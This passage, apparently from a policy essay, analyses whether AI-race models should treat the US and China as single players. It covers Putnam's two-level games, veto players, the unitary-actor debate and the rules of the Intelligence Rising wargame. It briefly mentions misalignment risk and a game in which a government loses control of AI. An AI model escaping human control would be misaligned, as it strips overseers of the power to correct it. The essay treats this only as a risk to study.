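Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic approval that an agreement needs before it can work, whether a Senate vote or informal consent. A country's win-set is the set of international deals that would gain this approval. Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

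In an invented example, the United States and China are negotiating how many inspections of AI data centres each country will undergo per year, with the same number for both. The American leader wants many inspections because she worries about secret training runs, and she needs at least 4. The Chinese leader worries about espionage and accepts at most 14. Any number from 4 to 14 would be acceptable to both. If they split the difference, they settle on 9.

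Now suppose that the American security agencies must also agree, and that they think fewer than 10 inspections would miss too much. This rules out deals from 4 to 9 and leaves the leaders a range of 10 to 14. Splitting the difference gives 12, which is closer to what the United States wants. If the security ministry in Beijing also has a veto and accepts no more than 8, no number will satisfy everyone.

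| Who must agree | American minimum | Chinese maximum | Possible deals | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two leaders | 4 | 14 | 4 to 14 | 9 |
| The leaders and the US security agencies | 10 | 14 | 10 to 14 | 12 |
| The leaders and China's security ministry | 4 | 8 | 4 to 8 | 6 |
| The leaders, the agencies and the ministry | 10 | 8 | None | None |

In the last row, the negotiations fail even though both leaders want a deal and would accept any of 11 numbers. An observer who treated each country as one player might conclude that one leader preferred to race. A modeller could avoid that mistake by entering 10 as the American minimum and 8 as the Chinese maximum, but would first have to find out who holds a veto in each country and what they would accept.

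The example is simplified. Real negotiators can trade the number of inspections against their length, or let inspectors see only some buildings. They also don't have to split the difference. But any such trade has to satisfy the agencies and the ministry as well as the leaders.

### When tied hands help

The second row of the table illustrates a point that Putnam takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions". The American leader in the example would accept 4 inspections, but she gets 12 instead of 9 because she can truthfully say that her agencies will reject anything below 10.

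American presidents have used this tactic. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam reports that complaining about domestic constraints is a standard opening move in hard negotiations.

The tactic fails if the minimum is set too high. In the example, China's limit is 14, so the ideal minimum for the United States would also be 14, because China would then have to accept 14 or have no agreement. A minimum of 15 would rule out a deal. The Americans do not know China's limit, so they cannot tell how far they can safely push. Schelling also warned that a negotiator who cannot move may demand more than the other side can concede.

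A domestic constraint also helps a negotiator more if it is easy to see. Congress debates and votes in public, so foreign governments find a president believable when he blames it. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have more trouble claiming that domestic pressure prevents a concession. In the inspection talks, the Chinese leader might tell the truth about his security ministry and still fail to convince the Americans, who assume he could overrule it. They would then hold out for more than 8 inspections and get nothing.

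### Promises that leaders cannot keep

In payoff models of an AI race, a government chooses to break an agreement because it expects to gain. Putnam calls this voluntary defection. In an involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the agreement but cannot get the necessary approval or cooperation at home.

Suppose the two leaders in the example sign a deal for 9 inspections before the American agencies have given their view, and the agencies then refuse to let the inspectors in. In Beijing, this may look just like cheating. It may even be cheating, because, as Putnam points out, a government that has decided to break its word has a reason to blame its domestic opponents.

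The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More inspections and heavier penalties deter a government tempted to cheat, but they do little to help a president who cannot control her agencies. They might make her position worse if the agencies object to the inspections. The grim trigger strategy described earlier, in which one breach ends restraint for good, would punish her for something she tried to prevent.

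The Bonn case supports the view that a government's inability to keep a promise can be a greater worry than its unwillingness. Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before President Carter decided to free oil prices, and nearly two years before that decision took effect. By then he had what he wanted from them, so in a simple prisoner's dilemma he would have broken his promise, but almost nobody in his administration treated it as irrelevant. The negotiators had spent much of their time on whether Carter could deliver and had included no safeguards against cheating.

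Close allies who meet every year, however, have strong reasons to keep their word, and the United States and China trust each other much less. Deliberate cheating would be a serious problem for an AI agreement between them, and involuntary defection would be an additional risk.

Governments can prepare for domestic opposition in advance. In the 1960s, American negotiators promised in trade talks to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. The Trade Act of 1974 therefore guaranteed that Congress would vote on the next agreement as a whole, without amendments. It also set up committees through which industries could follow the negotiations and see what trade-offs their demands involved. A similar arrangement for AI would bring the security agencies and the companies into the talks before the leaders settled on a number.

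### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

The size of a win-set depends partly on what people at home expect to happen without a deal, because they are choosing between this agreement and none. Groups that expect to do well without a deal are hard to satisfy. In the inspection talks, officials who think that the United States will win the race safely have little reason to compromise, while officials who expect a catastrophe would accept much weaker terms. A serious AI accident could therefore enlarge the win-sets in both countries even if the proposal stayed the same.

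Putnam argues that publicity can instead reduce the room for agreement, because a politically prominent issue often draws in groups that worry less about failure. That is one reason diplomats like secrecy. President Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to rally public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the effort failed.

Institutions also affect which deals a state can ratify. The US Senate's two-thirds rule allows 34 of 100 senators to block a treaty, so fewer treaties can pass than under a simple majority. Strong party discipline increases the number of deals a leader can expect to get approved, while a custom of seeking wide consensus, which Putnam attributes to Japan, reduces it.

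Leaders can also try to enlarge a win-set. During the Panama Canal debate, the Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements. Putnam stresses that a concession should go to those whose support is in doubt. In the invented talks, China might offer American companies access to its market without winning over the agencies that are blocking the deal. Allowing inspectors to keep sensors in a few large data centres might lower the agencies' minimum from 10 to 8. The two countries could then agree on exactly 8.

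Divisions at home do not always make agreement harder. Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B, either of which must beat "no agreement" in a simple majority vote. To make it concrete, let A be inspections of data centres and B a limit on the number of AI chips:

- In a divided country, 45 per cent of voters want inspections and would rather have no agreement than a chip limit. Another 45 per cent want a chip limit and would rather have no agreement than inspections. The remaining 10 per cent prefer the chip limit but would accept either. Each deal can pass with 55 per cent.
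- In a more united country, 90 per cent want inspections and would rather have no agreement than a chip limit, while 10 per cent would accept either. Inspections pass with everyone's support, but a chip limit gets only 10 per cent.

The divided country has more to offer a foreign partner that will accept only a chip limit. Putnam thinks domestic division most hinders agreement when people at home want the same thing and disagree only about how hard to push for it. A dispute over the number of inspections comes close to this. When people at home want different things, a foreign negotiator may find allies among them, as happened in Bonn.

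A leader may also refuse a deal that would pass. In 1919, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations attached, and Britain and France could accept the reservations. Wilson rejected them, and the United States never ratified the treaty. A split-state exercise should therefore let the player acting as leader reject a deal even when everyone else in the government supports it.

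Negotiators often know little about each other's domestic politics. Putnam found that the negotiators in Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries, and most American officials did not notice that Schmidt wanted the policy he was resisting. Each side in the inspection talks would have to guess what domestic politics would let the other side accept, while hearing claims meant to mislead it.

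### Veto players and the policy already in force

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, developed a general theory of vetoes in the 1990s and set it out in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. Tsebelis applies the idea to presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, which makes it possible to compare very different political systems.

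In veto player theory, a proposal can replace the policy already in force only if every veto player prefers it. Adding a veto player can reduce the number of possible changes but cannot increase it. Policy becomes more stable as the number of veto players rises and as their preferences move further apart.

Giving another office a veto makes agreement harder only if that office would reject deals the others would accept. Suppose that the US Commerce Department gains a veto over the inspection deal and wants at least 6 inspections. The security agencies already insist on 10, so any deal that satisfies them also satisfies the department. In an exercise, adding a player for the department would lengthen the meeting without making an agreement any less likely. Adding a player for China's security ministry would prevent the deal, because the ministry would accept at most 8 inspections. Designers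 who want to represent a divided state should look for the offices with the most demanding positions and a real power to block, and can often leave out the rest.

Vetoes protect whatever policy is in place. While companies are free to train ever larger models, vetoes favour the race, because those who want limits need the consent of everyone who holds a veto. If an agreement on limits were in force, and leaving it required the same consents, vetoes would protect the limits instead. A divided government is therefore slower than a united one to change its AI policy, but not inherently more cautious or more reckless.

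### The arithmetic of delay

Approvals take time, and each one can fail. Suppose that the inspection agreement needs the consent of three American bodies, each of which has an 80 per cent chance of saying yes, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all three agree is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 51 per cent. Each body is likely to approve, and yet the agreement has little better than an even chance. If China also needs three approvals on the same terms, the chance that all six succeed falls to about 26 per cent.

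Officials in the same government rarely decide independently, because they read the same reports and take cues from the president. If the three American bodies always made the same decision, the chance would remain 80 per cent, so the true figure is probably between 51 and 80 per cent.

A state that doubts whether its counterpart will approve a deal will also want better terms to make up for the risk. If an agreement would be worth 10 to China and has a 51 per cent chance of getting through in Washington, its expected value to China is only about 5. As Putnam observes, a state in this position also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

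Suppose each of the three American reviews takes 30 days. The government needs 90 days if the reviews run one after another and 30 if they run at the same time. Running them in sequence adds two months, even if nobody objects to anything.

Whether a 90-day delay matters depends on how fast AI is advancing. The American reviews would take up about a quarter of the 12 months that China allows itself in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. The same delay would not show up in *Intelligence Rising*, where each turn covers two years. An exercise can therefore leave out slow government simply because its turns are long.

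### Companies at the domestic table

Putnam's broad definition of ratification is useful for AI because companies have no vote on a treaty but can still determine whether it works. In his example, a debtor government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) an austerity programme. If labour unions withhold the cooperation it needs, ratification has failed, even if parliament has approved the programme. An AI company that owns the data centres and employs the engineers is in a similar position to the unions.

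This offers a way to interpret the broken treaties in *Intelligence Rising*. A company that secretly broke an agreement it had signed defected voluntarily. If its government didn't know, the country's breach was involuntary. A model with one player per state would show only that the United States had cheated. China's best response might be to help the American government monitor its own companies, for example by sharing what Chinese intelligence had learned, rather than accelerate in return.

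Companies can also take part in more than one country's internal bargaining. Putnam mentions mining firms that advise both their home government and the government of the country where they want to mine. The company teams in *Intelligence Rising* lobbied the rival government as well as their own. Putnam's basic model mostly leaves out such direct links between groups in different countries, and he calls this a considerable simplification. It probably matters more for AI than for many of the subjects he studied, because a few firms have so much of the relevant knowledge.

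The agencies on each side can make a deal harder to reach even when all of them favour one. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. When the United States prepared for talks on the law of the sea, the Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each department sets the national position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly find the whole package unacceptable. In AI talks, the security agencies might write the terms for inspections, the Commerce Department those for chip exports, and the companies those for trade secrets. China might reject the combined demands even if each one was reasonable alone.

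### Evidence beyond single cases

Much of this argument rests on well-chosen episodes, and a different selection might favour the view that a state acts as one. Putnam does cite one broader study, which is better support than a single crisis can give. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing examined a set of international crises, starting from the usual assumption that each state acts as one. They found that the top decision-makers were divided in half of the cases, and they concluded that knowledge of internal bargaining significantly improved predictions of the outcome. In the other half, the leaders were united, and a single player might have been enough to represent the state.

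Putnam also thought that a crucial test between his theory and the unitary model would be how often governments aim offers and threats at domestic groups in another country whose support is uncertain. The unitary model treats states as single players, so it predicts that a government will care about the total value of its offers and threats to the other country. Putnam's theory predicts that it will target the uncertain groups even when a different offer would be worth more to the country as a whole. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a later volume of case studies, took up the wider idea of the two-level game.

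Organisers of AI exercises could use the same test. In a split-state exercise, they could record whether the Chinese players address their proposals to the American president or try to win over the security agency that is holding up the deal. They could then see whether offers aimed at the agency succeed more often.

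## The case that one player per state is enough

Defenders of the simpler model can accept that officials quarrel. They claim that the quarrels seldom change what a state does abroad, either because one person settles them or because the people involved want much the same thing. A modeller can then treat the state as a unitary actor. According to Bendor and Hammond, scholars of international relations make this assumption mainly so that they can concentrate on the strategic relations among nations.

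### The president picks the players

A year after Allison's book, Stephen Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) called the bureaucratic view of foreign policy misleading because it obscures the president's power. Krasner argued that theorists of bureaucratic politics wrongly take officials' preferences as given and independent of one another. The president appoints the department heads, who share his beliefs more than a random group of candidates would and owe him their positions, and he can dismiss them if they disagree too much.

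The president also decides whom to listen to. Robert Kennedy's office did not entitle him to a say over the missiles in Cuba, but his brother, the president, wanted him in the discussions. Secretary of State William Rogers was sidelined during President Nixon's trip to China. A president can also move tasks from one agency to another, set up new agencies and influence their budgets.

If the role briefs for a defence secretary and a commerce secretary set unrelated goals, the players will probably clash more than two real officials chosen by the same president would.

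Krasner accepts that agencies sometimes make policy on their own, but thinks they can do so only when the president is not paying attention. A president who cares about an issue can demand more options or get them elsewhere. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study by Kohl that supports him. Kohl compared several models of how presidents deal with subordinates and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference.

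The single player is therefore a better stand-in for the state on some issues than on others. A president might follow talks with China closely and never look at the rules for licensing chip exports. An essay in VQR, an American literary quarterly, argues that senior officials make a hundred equally important decisions for every one the president makes in public, and that these gradually commit him to a course. The number is rhetorical, but a president who turns to AI late inherits what his officials have already started. Krasner could answer that the president should have paid attention sooner. That may settle who is to blame, but a forecaster still needs to know what the officials did in the meantime.

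Krasner also objects on democratic grounds. If nobody can control the bureaucracy, voters have no reason to punish a president for what the government does. This is a good reason to hold presidents responsible, but not evidence that they control the bureaucracy.

His argument also covers only some of the domestic players, because presidents appoint cabinet members but not senators or the chief executives of AI companies. Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with cabinet members he can dismiss, and one of their answers is that some of them have allies in Congress who can make trouble for him. An official's apparent power in a meeting may therefore come from someone outside it.

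### The blockade reconsidered

Krasner reexamined Allison's evidence from the Cuban missile crisis and found less bureaucratic influence than Allison had. In his view, the most important decision was to rule out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy. Only Kennedy could make that decision, and another president might have made a different one. The bureaucracy could then influence only the choice between a blockade and an air strike.

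Allison had partly blamed a quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force for the ten-day delay in finding the missiles. Krasner points out that a U-2 set out on 9 October but abandoned its mission when its engine failed, and bad weather then caused further delay. The quarrel therefore accounts for five days at most. In September, the committee in charge had restricted such flights because new anti-aircraft missiles made it more likely that Cuba would shoot one down. Losing a plane would have embarrassed Kennedy, who was publicly urging patience, so Krasner thinks the committee was following the president's policy and not its own interests.

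He also doubts that a more optimistic estimate from the Air Force would have led to an air strike. Kennedy had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion to distrust such estimates, and a blockade left him free to bomb later. After Kennedy announced the blockade, the United States followed 20 high-altitude flights with 85 low-level ones, which suggests that intelligence officers were not sure they had found every site.

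Bendor and Hammond reach a similar conclusion from Allison's own account. If bargaining had produced the blockade as a result nobody intended, we would expect Kennedy to have preferred another option, and they find no evidence that he did. The coalition Allison describes against the air strike was made up of the advisers Kennedy trusted most, and he came to share their view, so they may have been advising him rather than bargaining with him.

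Krasner finds Allison more convincing on how the government carried out its decisions. Kennedy gave the crisis nearly all his time and still struggled to control events. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew it had made contact with them, and an American U-2 strayed over Siberia. Either event could have led the Soviet Union to escalate. A single player may therefore predict a leader's orders well but miss much of what the other side sees.

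### Was the simpler model given a fair test?

Bendor and Hammond mainly complain that Allison made his Model I too weak to be a serious competitor. His unitary state seems to pursue one goal, chooses once and faces no uncertainty, and the model includes little about how an opponent might respond. Treating a state as one player requires none of these simplifications. A rational actor can weigh several goals, compare present gains with later ones, and allow for what it does not know. The Soviet Union, for example, could have sent missiles to Cuba to improve the nuclear balance, protect an ally and damage American prestige at once.

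A small game shows that a unitary state can even behave unpredictably on purpose. The United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles there or not. Close inspection deters the Soviets from installing missiles, but if they aren't installing any, the Americans would rather save the cost of inspecting closely. Casual inspection then tempts the Soviets to install missiles, which makes close inspection worthwhile again.

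If both sides choose at the same time, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so each has to choose unpredictably. In Bendor and Hammond's example, the United States gets 1 if it inspects closely and there are missiles, 2 if it inspects casually and there are none, and −1 otherwise. The two kinds of inspection are equally good for the United States only if the Soviets install missiles 60 per cent of the time, in which case each is worth 0.2 on average.

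Suppose American inspections under an AI agreement are thorough one month and lax the next. A feud between agencies could explain this, but so could a united government varying the inspections deliberately. Inconsistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence of internal friction unless someone can show who disagreed.

Officials who want the same thing may still disagree about how to get it, and Bendor and Hammond expect them to try persuasion before they bargain. In RAND's exercises, for example, participants disagreed about who was behind an attack and how dangerous AGI would be. A modeller might represent such a group as one player who is unsure of the answer, provided the group can settle on a common estimate.

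Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's bureaucratic model includes so many factors that almost any outcome would fit it. An exercise with 20 roles can have the same problem. If it ends differently from an exercise with two, the organisers may not be able to tell which of the added roles caused the difference.

Bendor and Hammond do not conclude that one player is enough. They would prefer a small model of a divided government, perhaps limited to the domestic political environment and the executive branch's chain of command. Their critique weakens Allison's case against treating the state as a unitary actor, but it also counts against payoff models in which states have no uncertainty and choose only once.

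### When time is short

Defenders of the simpler model can also argue that leaders are least likely to delegate the decisions that matter most. In October 1962, Kennedy bypassed the usual channels by forming a small executive committee, and he handled details he would normally have left to subordinates. On 27 October, after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, the committee decided to bomb an anti-aircraft base, but Kennedy overruled it.

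An AI crisis might concentrate power in the same way. If American intelligence reported that China was weeks away from superintelligence, the president and a few advisers would probably decide what to do, and a regulator's usual consultations would play little part. One player could then represent the decision fairly well.

But a leader in a hurry also depends more on what the agencies have prepared. Krasner concedes that this was true in the missile crisis, when Kennedy had to choose before civilian experts had corrected the Air Force's mistaken estimate. With more time, he could have asked for better options. Agencies can therefore limit a decision even when they have no vote on it.

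A small group may also be divided, as Snyder and Diesing found in half of the crises they examined. And much of a race to AGI would be routine work, with governments setting budgets, approving power stations and issuing export licences through ordinary channels over several years. The argument from crisis supports using a single player for the last few weeks of the race, but gives little support for using one in the years before.

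### Putting domestic politics into the payoffs

A modeller can sometimes account for domestic politics by changing the payoffs instead of adding players. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, restraint is worth 3 to the United States if China also holds back and 0 if China races. Suppose racing reduces the American president's support at home, perhaps because voters object to new data centres. The modeller can subtract a penalty for that lost support from both of the United States' payoffs for racing and leave its payoffs for restraint unchanged.

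| Domestic cost of racing | US races alone | Both race | Best choice for the US | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | Race whatever China does | Both race |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Do what China does | Both race |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Hold back whatever China does | China races alone |

At a cost of 1.5, the president would now rather hold back if China did. The outcome stays the same, because China still races and her best response is to race as well. A model should leave out whatever does not change its prediction, so someone who only wants to forecast whether the two countries will race can ignore the voters unless the cost exceeds 2.

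But whether a detail can be ignored also depends on the other country. If China's leader faced a domestic penalty of 1.5 too, restraint by both would become a second stable outcome, and the American penalty would matter. A modeller who had already dropped it as irrelevant would miss the possibility of an agreement.

This way of including domestic politics is exact when one leader decides, considers every domestic consequence when ranking outcomes, and can rely on others to carry out the decision. It can also work when several people have a veto but disagree only about how much of one thing they want. In the inspection talks in the previous section, for example, one limit per country was enough.

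A unitary model simplifies the analysis, but the modeller still has to study domestic politics to find the right numbers. Interviews, polls or a split-state exercise might suggest how much a policy would hurt a president politically, and the answer could change after an election.

### What RAND's model includes

RAND's prisoner's dilemma study treats each state as a single player, and its possible extensions show how much such a model can include. Abraham and colleagues suggest adding private firms and other states as players, letting countries move at different times, and allowing the two governments to judge the same risks differently. They do not list bargaining between parts of the same government.

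They do mention that hurried development might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash might then slow AI progress and reduce the advantage of accelerating. The formula in the first section, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, can represent this without another player. Suppose the prospect of a backlash in either country raises *x*, the slower country's chance of arriving first, from 0.25 to 0.4. If *A* and *B* stay at 10 and 2, the left side falls from 2 to 0.8. With a shared catastrophe cost *c* of 1, accelerating was the better choice before, but restraint by both is now stable.

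A longer version of the model gives domestic politics another way in. Each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. In any round, there is a chance *p* that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries receive a return on the progress they have made so far. Each receives *C* if both keep to the baseline pace, while a country that accelerates alone receives *F*. Mutual restraint is stable when

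((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With the original numbers (*x* = 0.25, *c* = 1 and an 80 per cent chance in each round that AGI does not arrive), the left side is 0.25. If *C* and *F* are both 1, each country would rather accelerate. If accelerating also loses a government 0.5 in public support each round, *F* drops to 0.5 and mutual restraint becomes stable. The same loss would not be enough if AGI had an even chance of arriving each round, because the left side would be 1. Domestic opposition therefore affects the choice more when governments expect a long race.

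Other modellers have used the two-state approach to study a wider range of threats. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a game in which the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. It then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which worsens the rivalry. Finally, it adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could make cooperation possible. All of these questions concern what the two states can do to each other, and they would be much harder to analyse if each state were also split into four players.

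### When no single ranking represents the state

Changing the payoffs works only if the state ranks outcomes consistently. A group can lack a consistent ranking even when every member has one. Suppose three American bodies decide by majority vote whether to race, to cap the size of training runs or to pause development. The legislature ranks the cap last, because it would slow American companies without removing the danger.

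| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security agencies** | Race | Cap | Pause |
| **Regulator** | Cap | Pause | Race |
| **Legislature** | Pause | Race | Cap |

The agencies and the legislature prefer racing to a cap, the agencies and the regulator prefer a cap to a pause, and the regulator and the legislature prefer a pause to racing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so a modeller has no single American ranking to enter in a table.

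The result depends on the order of the votes. When the three bodies vote, racing beats a cap, a cap beats a pause, and a pause beats racing, so the policy left out of the first vote wins the second. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore get any of the three policies without changing anyone's mind. Bendor and Hammond note that the structure of a government department can have a similar effect, because it determines which proposals officials compare first.

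Defenders of the unitary model can reply that a US president need not accept the majority view of her advisers. If she makes the final decision, her own ranking is enough. The example is a greater problem for legislatures and coalition cabinets, which may decide by vote. Even there, a cycle is not inevitable. If the legislature ranked the cap second instead of last, the cap would beat both alternatives. A pause would also beat racing, so the majority ranking would match the regulator's.

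Another difficulty is that a state may not know who can block a deal in the other country. In another version of the inspection talks, the American leader faces no veto at home but does not know whether China's security ministry has one. China's limit is 8 inspections if the ministry has a veto and 14 if it does not, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. For simplicity, a deal is worth 1 to her for each inspection above her minimum of 4.

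She can ask for 8, which China will accept either way, and gain 4. Or she can ask for 14, which has a 50 per cent chance of success and would gain her 10, for an average gain of 5. If she can make only one offer, she should ask for 14. The talks will then fail half the time, even though everyone with a veto would have accepted 8.

A modeller could still use one Chinese player by giving it two possible limits, 8 and 14, and telling the American player the odds. Bendor and Hammond point out that game theorists have methods for this kind of uncertainty. But the model would then depend on an estimate of who holds power in Beijing. A model with one fixed Chinese limit, known to both sides, would predict a deal every time. It would also give the Americans no way to tell from a refusal whether to persuade the leader or reassure the ministry.

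### Deciding whom to leave out

*Intelligence Rising* provides some support for using few players. Its designers found that teams with neither advanced AI nor authority over it seldom had much effect on the early games. After running many more games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the power to steer AI is very unequally distributed, partly because the most advanced models need enormous computing resources. They also report that teams typically formed national blocs, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China.

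These observations support leaving out players without power, but not combining the powerful ones in each country. Some of the powerful players were companies, and American companies often kept secrets from their own government even though they sided with it against China. The designers' choice of two governments and two companies fits their experience better than one player per state would.

The number of players a designer needs may also depend on whether a country is racing or holding back. Bendor and Hammond give the example of the US Navy's Polaris missile programme, in which several teams worked independently on the same key component and the Navy needed only one to succeed. Suppose that three American companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of building AGI by a certain date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. If an internal dispute stops one company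 completely, the chance is still 75 per cent. One player could therefore represent the country's ability to race without much loss of accuracy.

An agreement to stop works only if all three companies comply, so the odds are calculated in the same way as for the three approvals in the previous section, and each extra company adds another chance of failure. A model with a single American player that always kept its promises would leave out every case in which one company broke the agreement.

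## The case that the exercises produce the friction themselves

Some critics accept that extra players change how an exercise ends, but attribute the change to the exercise itself rather than to politics. If a designer gives the president very few actions and then reports that presidents act slowly, the slowness comes from the designer's rule. These critics can still think that real governments are divided, since they doubt only that a role-play can show it.

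Designers of military wargames have long looked for faults of this kind. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) divides a wargame into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, participants and analysis, and recommends checking each as a possible source of failure. It defines failure as not meeting the game's objectives, so a game can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising* as primarily a teaching exercise, meant partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A session in which a distracted government loses control of AI may teach players about those risks very well even if it is poor evidence of how governments would behave.

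### Results and the rules beside them

Most of the friction reported from *Intelligence Rising* has a rule or a design decision close by that could have produced it.

| Reported result | Rule or design decision that could produce it | What the rule leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Government policy came late | Two policy actions per turn, or four in a presidential term | Why teams spent their actions on less urgent problems |
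| Elections disrupted US strategy | Dice decide the presidency every second turn, and the US team must play the winner | How much of the old strategy players abandoned |
| Nationalising a company was harder in the United States | Extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Why US companies bargained and refused requests when no check applied |
| Companies outran governments | The designers say they built this in | Which companies kept secrets, and from whom |
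| Companies broke agreements | Companies can win separately from their governments, and the facilitator may privately offer each party the chance to defect | Why American companies deceived their government more often than Chinese ones did |
| China acted as one | The election and the takeover checks apply to the United States | Why the Chinese teams chose to sit and plan together |

The two-action limit comes from the 2019 tabletop game, and the online version kept it. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, allows each team two actions per round, at least one of them public. A round covers two years and a presidential election is held every second round, so the US government has four actions per presidential term, at most two of them secret. In a game of four to six rounds, it has eight to 12 actions.

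A real administration can work on export controls, visas, procurement and safety standards at the same time because different departments handle them. In the game, a team pursuing each of these separately would use up a whole term. The limit therefore removes one of the main advantages of a large bureaucracy, its ability to work on many things in parallel.

Actions can also fail. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. An action that gets two dice and needs one success has a 1 − (2/3)² chance of succeeding, or about 56 per cent, so four such actions produce an average of about 2.2 successful policies per term. If the team spends one action on winning the next election, the other three produce about 1.7.

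Every team must assign all its AI researchers each round, in addition to taking its two actions. Technology can therefore advance every round without using up actions, while each new law or treaty uses up part of a government's small allowance. Governments have researchers too, but only governments can pass laws and negotiate treaties. The designers admit that they meant companies to get ahead of governments that did not act early, and these rules alone would make that result likely.

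Players' accounts of one online game show how much the limit on actions can matter. China was close to winning through its cyber power, so the two people playing the United States agreed to overlook Alphabet's work on cyber weapons, which broke an international agreement they had helped negotiate. The Alphabet player used the opportunity to pursue AGI. One of the US players wrote that by the time they noticed, their team had used both its actions for the round. The player thought of asking the facilitator to allow military action against the company anyway, but only after the two minutes available had passed. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters. A real president could take a third decision within two years, so the outcome does not show that Washington cannot control its companies.

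The election dice also make a change of party likely. In a six-round game, a president elected after the second or fourth round still has time to change course. If each election had an even chance of bringing the other party to power, 75 per cent of games would include at least one such change. The United States does hold a presidential election every four years, but the designers decided that the US team should have to play the new president.

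The takeover checks produce friction even more directly. Suppose the American and Chinese teams each try to nationalise a company 20 times, and only the American attempts must pass a check, with a 60 per cent chance of success. The United States will complete about 12 takeovers and China all 20, even if the players on both sides behave identically. If the check rests on sound knowledge of American law, the designers had that knowledge before the game, and running the game did not add to it.

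### Why companies had a reason to defect

Under the game's rules, a company and its own government also win separately. According to the slides, a team can win by safely developing a transformative technology or by keeping one of its powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) three points above the next highest for a full turn. Alphabet and the US government are different teams, so a company that gives the government its breakthrough may be helping a competitor. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. The slides list no way for all the teams to win together.

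One US player in the online game first sought a safety agreement simply because cooperation seemed appealing, although the rules did not reward it. The player later regretted how easily a slim chance of winning had displaced that aim, and wished for a version that everyone could win together.

The facilitator supplied another reason to defect. The agreement covered Alphabet and Tencent, the two companies with players, but the facilitator explained that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, would continue their research. The Alphabet player later said that if someone was going to develop transformative AI, it had better be Alphabet, which had the most researchers and had done the most work on safety. Part of the motive for what looks like corporate disloyalty therefore came from the facilitator's account of the other companies. The motive is plausible, since real companies have made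 similar arguments about their competitors, but the game cannot show how often it would lead a company to break a treaty.

### What a role brief does to its reader

Designers can produce friction without writing a rule for it. If a defence secretary's brief asks for the rapid deployment of AI weapons and a regulator's asks for a halt to unsafe deployment, the two players will argue, and their argument will mainly reflect what the designer wrote. In *AGI development role playing game*, a spin-off of *Intelligence Rising* for eight to 20 players, each group receives goals, resources and weaknesses that limit its actions. If a designer listed a hostile Congress among the US government's weaknesses, trouble from Congress would be an expected result of the design.

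General instructions can add to the conflict. In the early free-form games that led to *Intelligence Rising*, Avin and colleagues asked participants to try to bring about a world that suited their role's goals, and afterwards to judge how well the role had met them. A player who gave way for the good of the country might reasonably feel that they had played badly. Avin and colleagues also wanted conflict, because they believe a role-play is less likely to produce surprising scenarios without an adversary.

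They suggested, as a rule of thumb, that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality. In a game with four teams taking two actions in each of five rounds, that would be four actions out of 40. This is a sensible way to explore possible futures, but if one of those four is a company's secret breach of a treaty, it may decide the game and be what everyone remembers most.

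A brief can also change how a player reads the evidence, even if it does not tell the player to disagree with anyone. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, randomly assigned 98 business students to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of case material. They first guessed how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff, with a reward for accuracy, and then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the final result counted towards the students' grades.

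In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiff's prediction was on average almost $22,000 higher than the defendant's, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, where the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average difference was less than $5,000 and only 4 per cent failed to settle.

The students wanted a good result for their side, but they still disagreed about the award when they had a reason to predict it correctly. Similarly, two players in an AI exercise might read the same intelligence report on a Chinese AI programme, and the one representing a security agency might sincerely find it more alarming than the one representing a trade department would, even if they would have agreed before receiving their roles.

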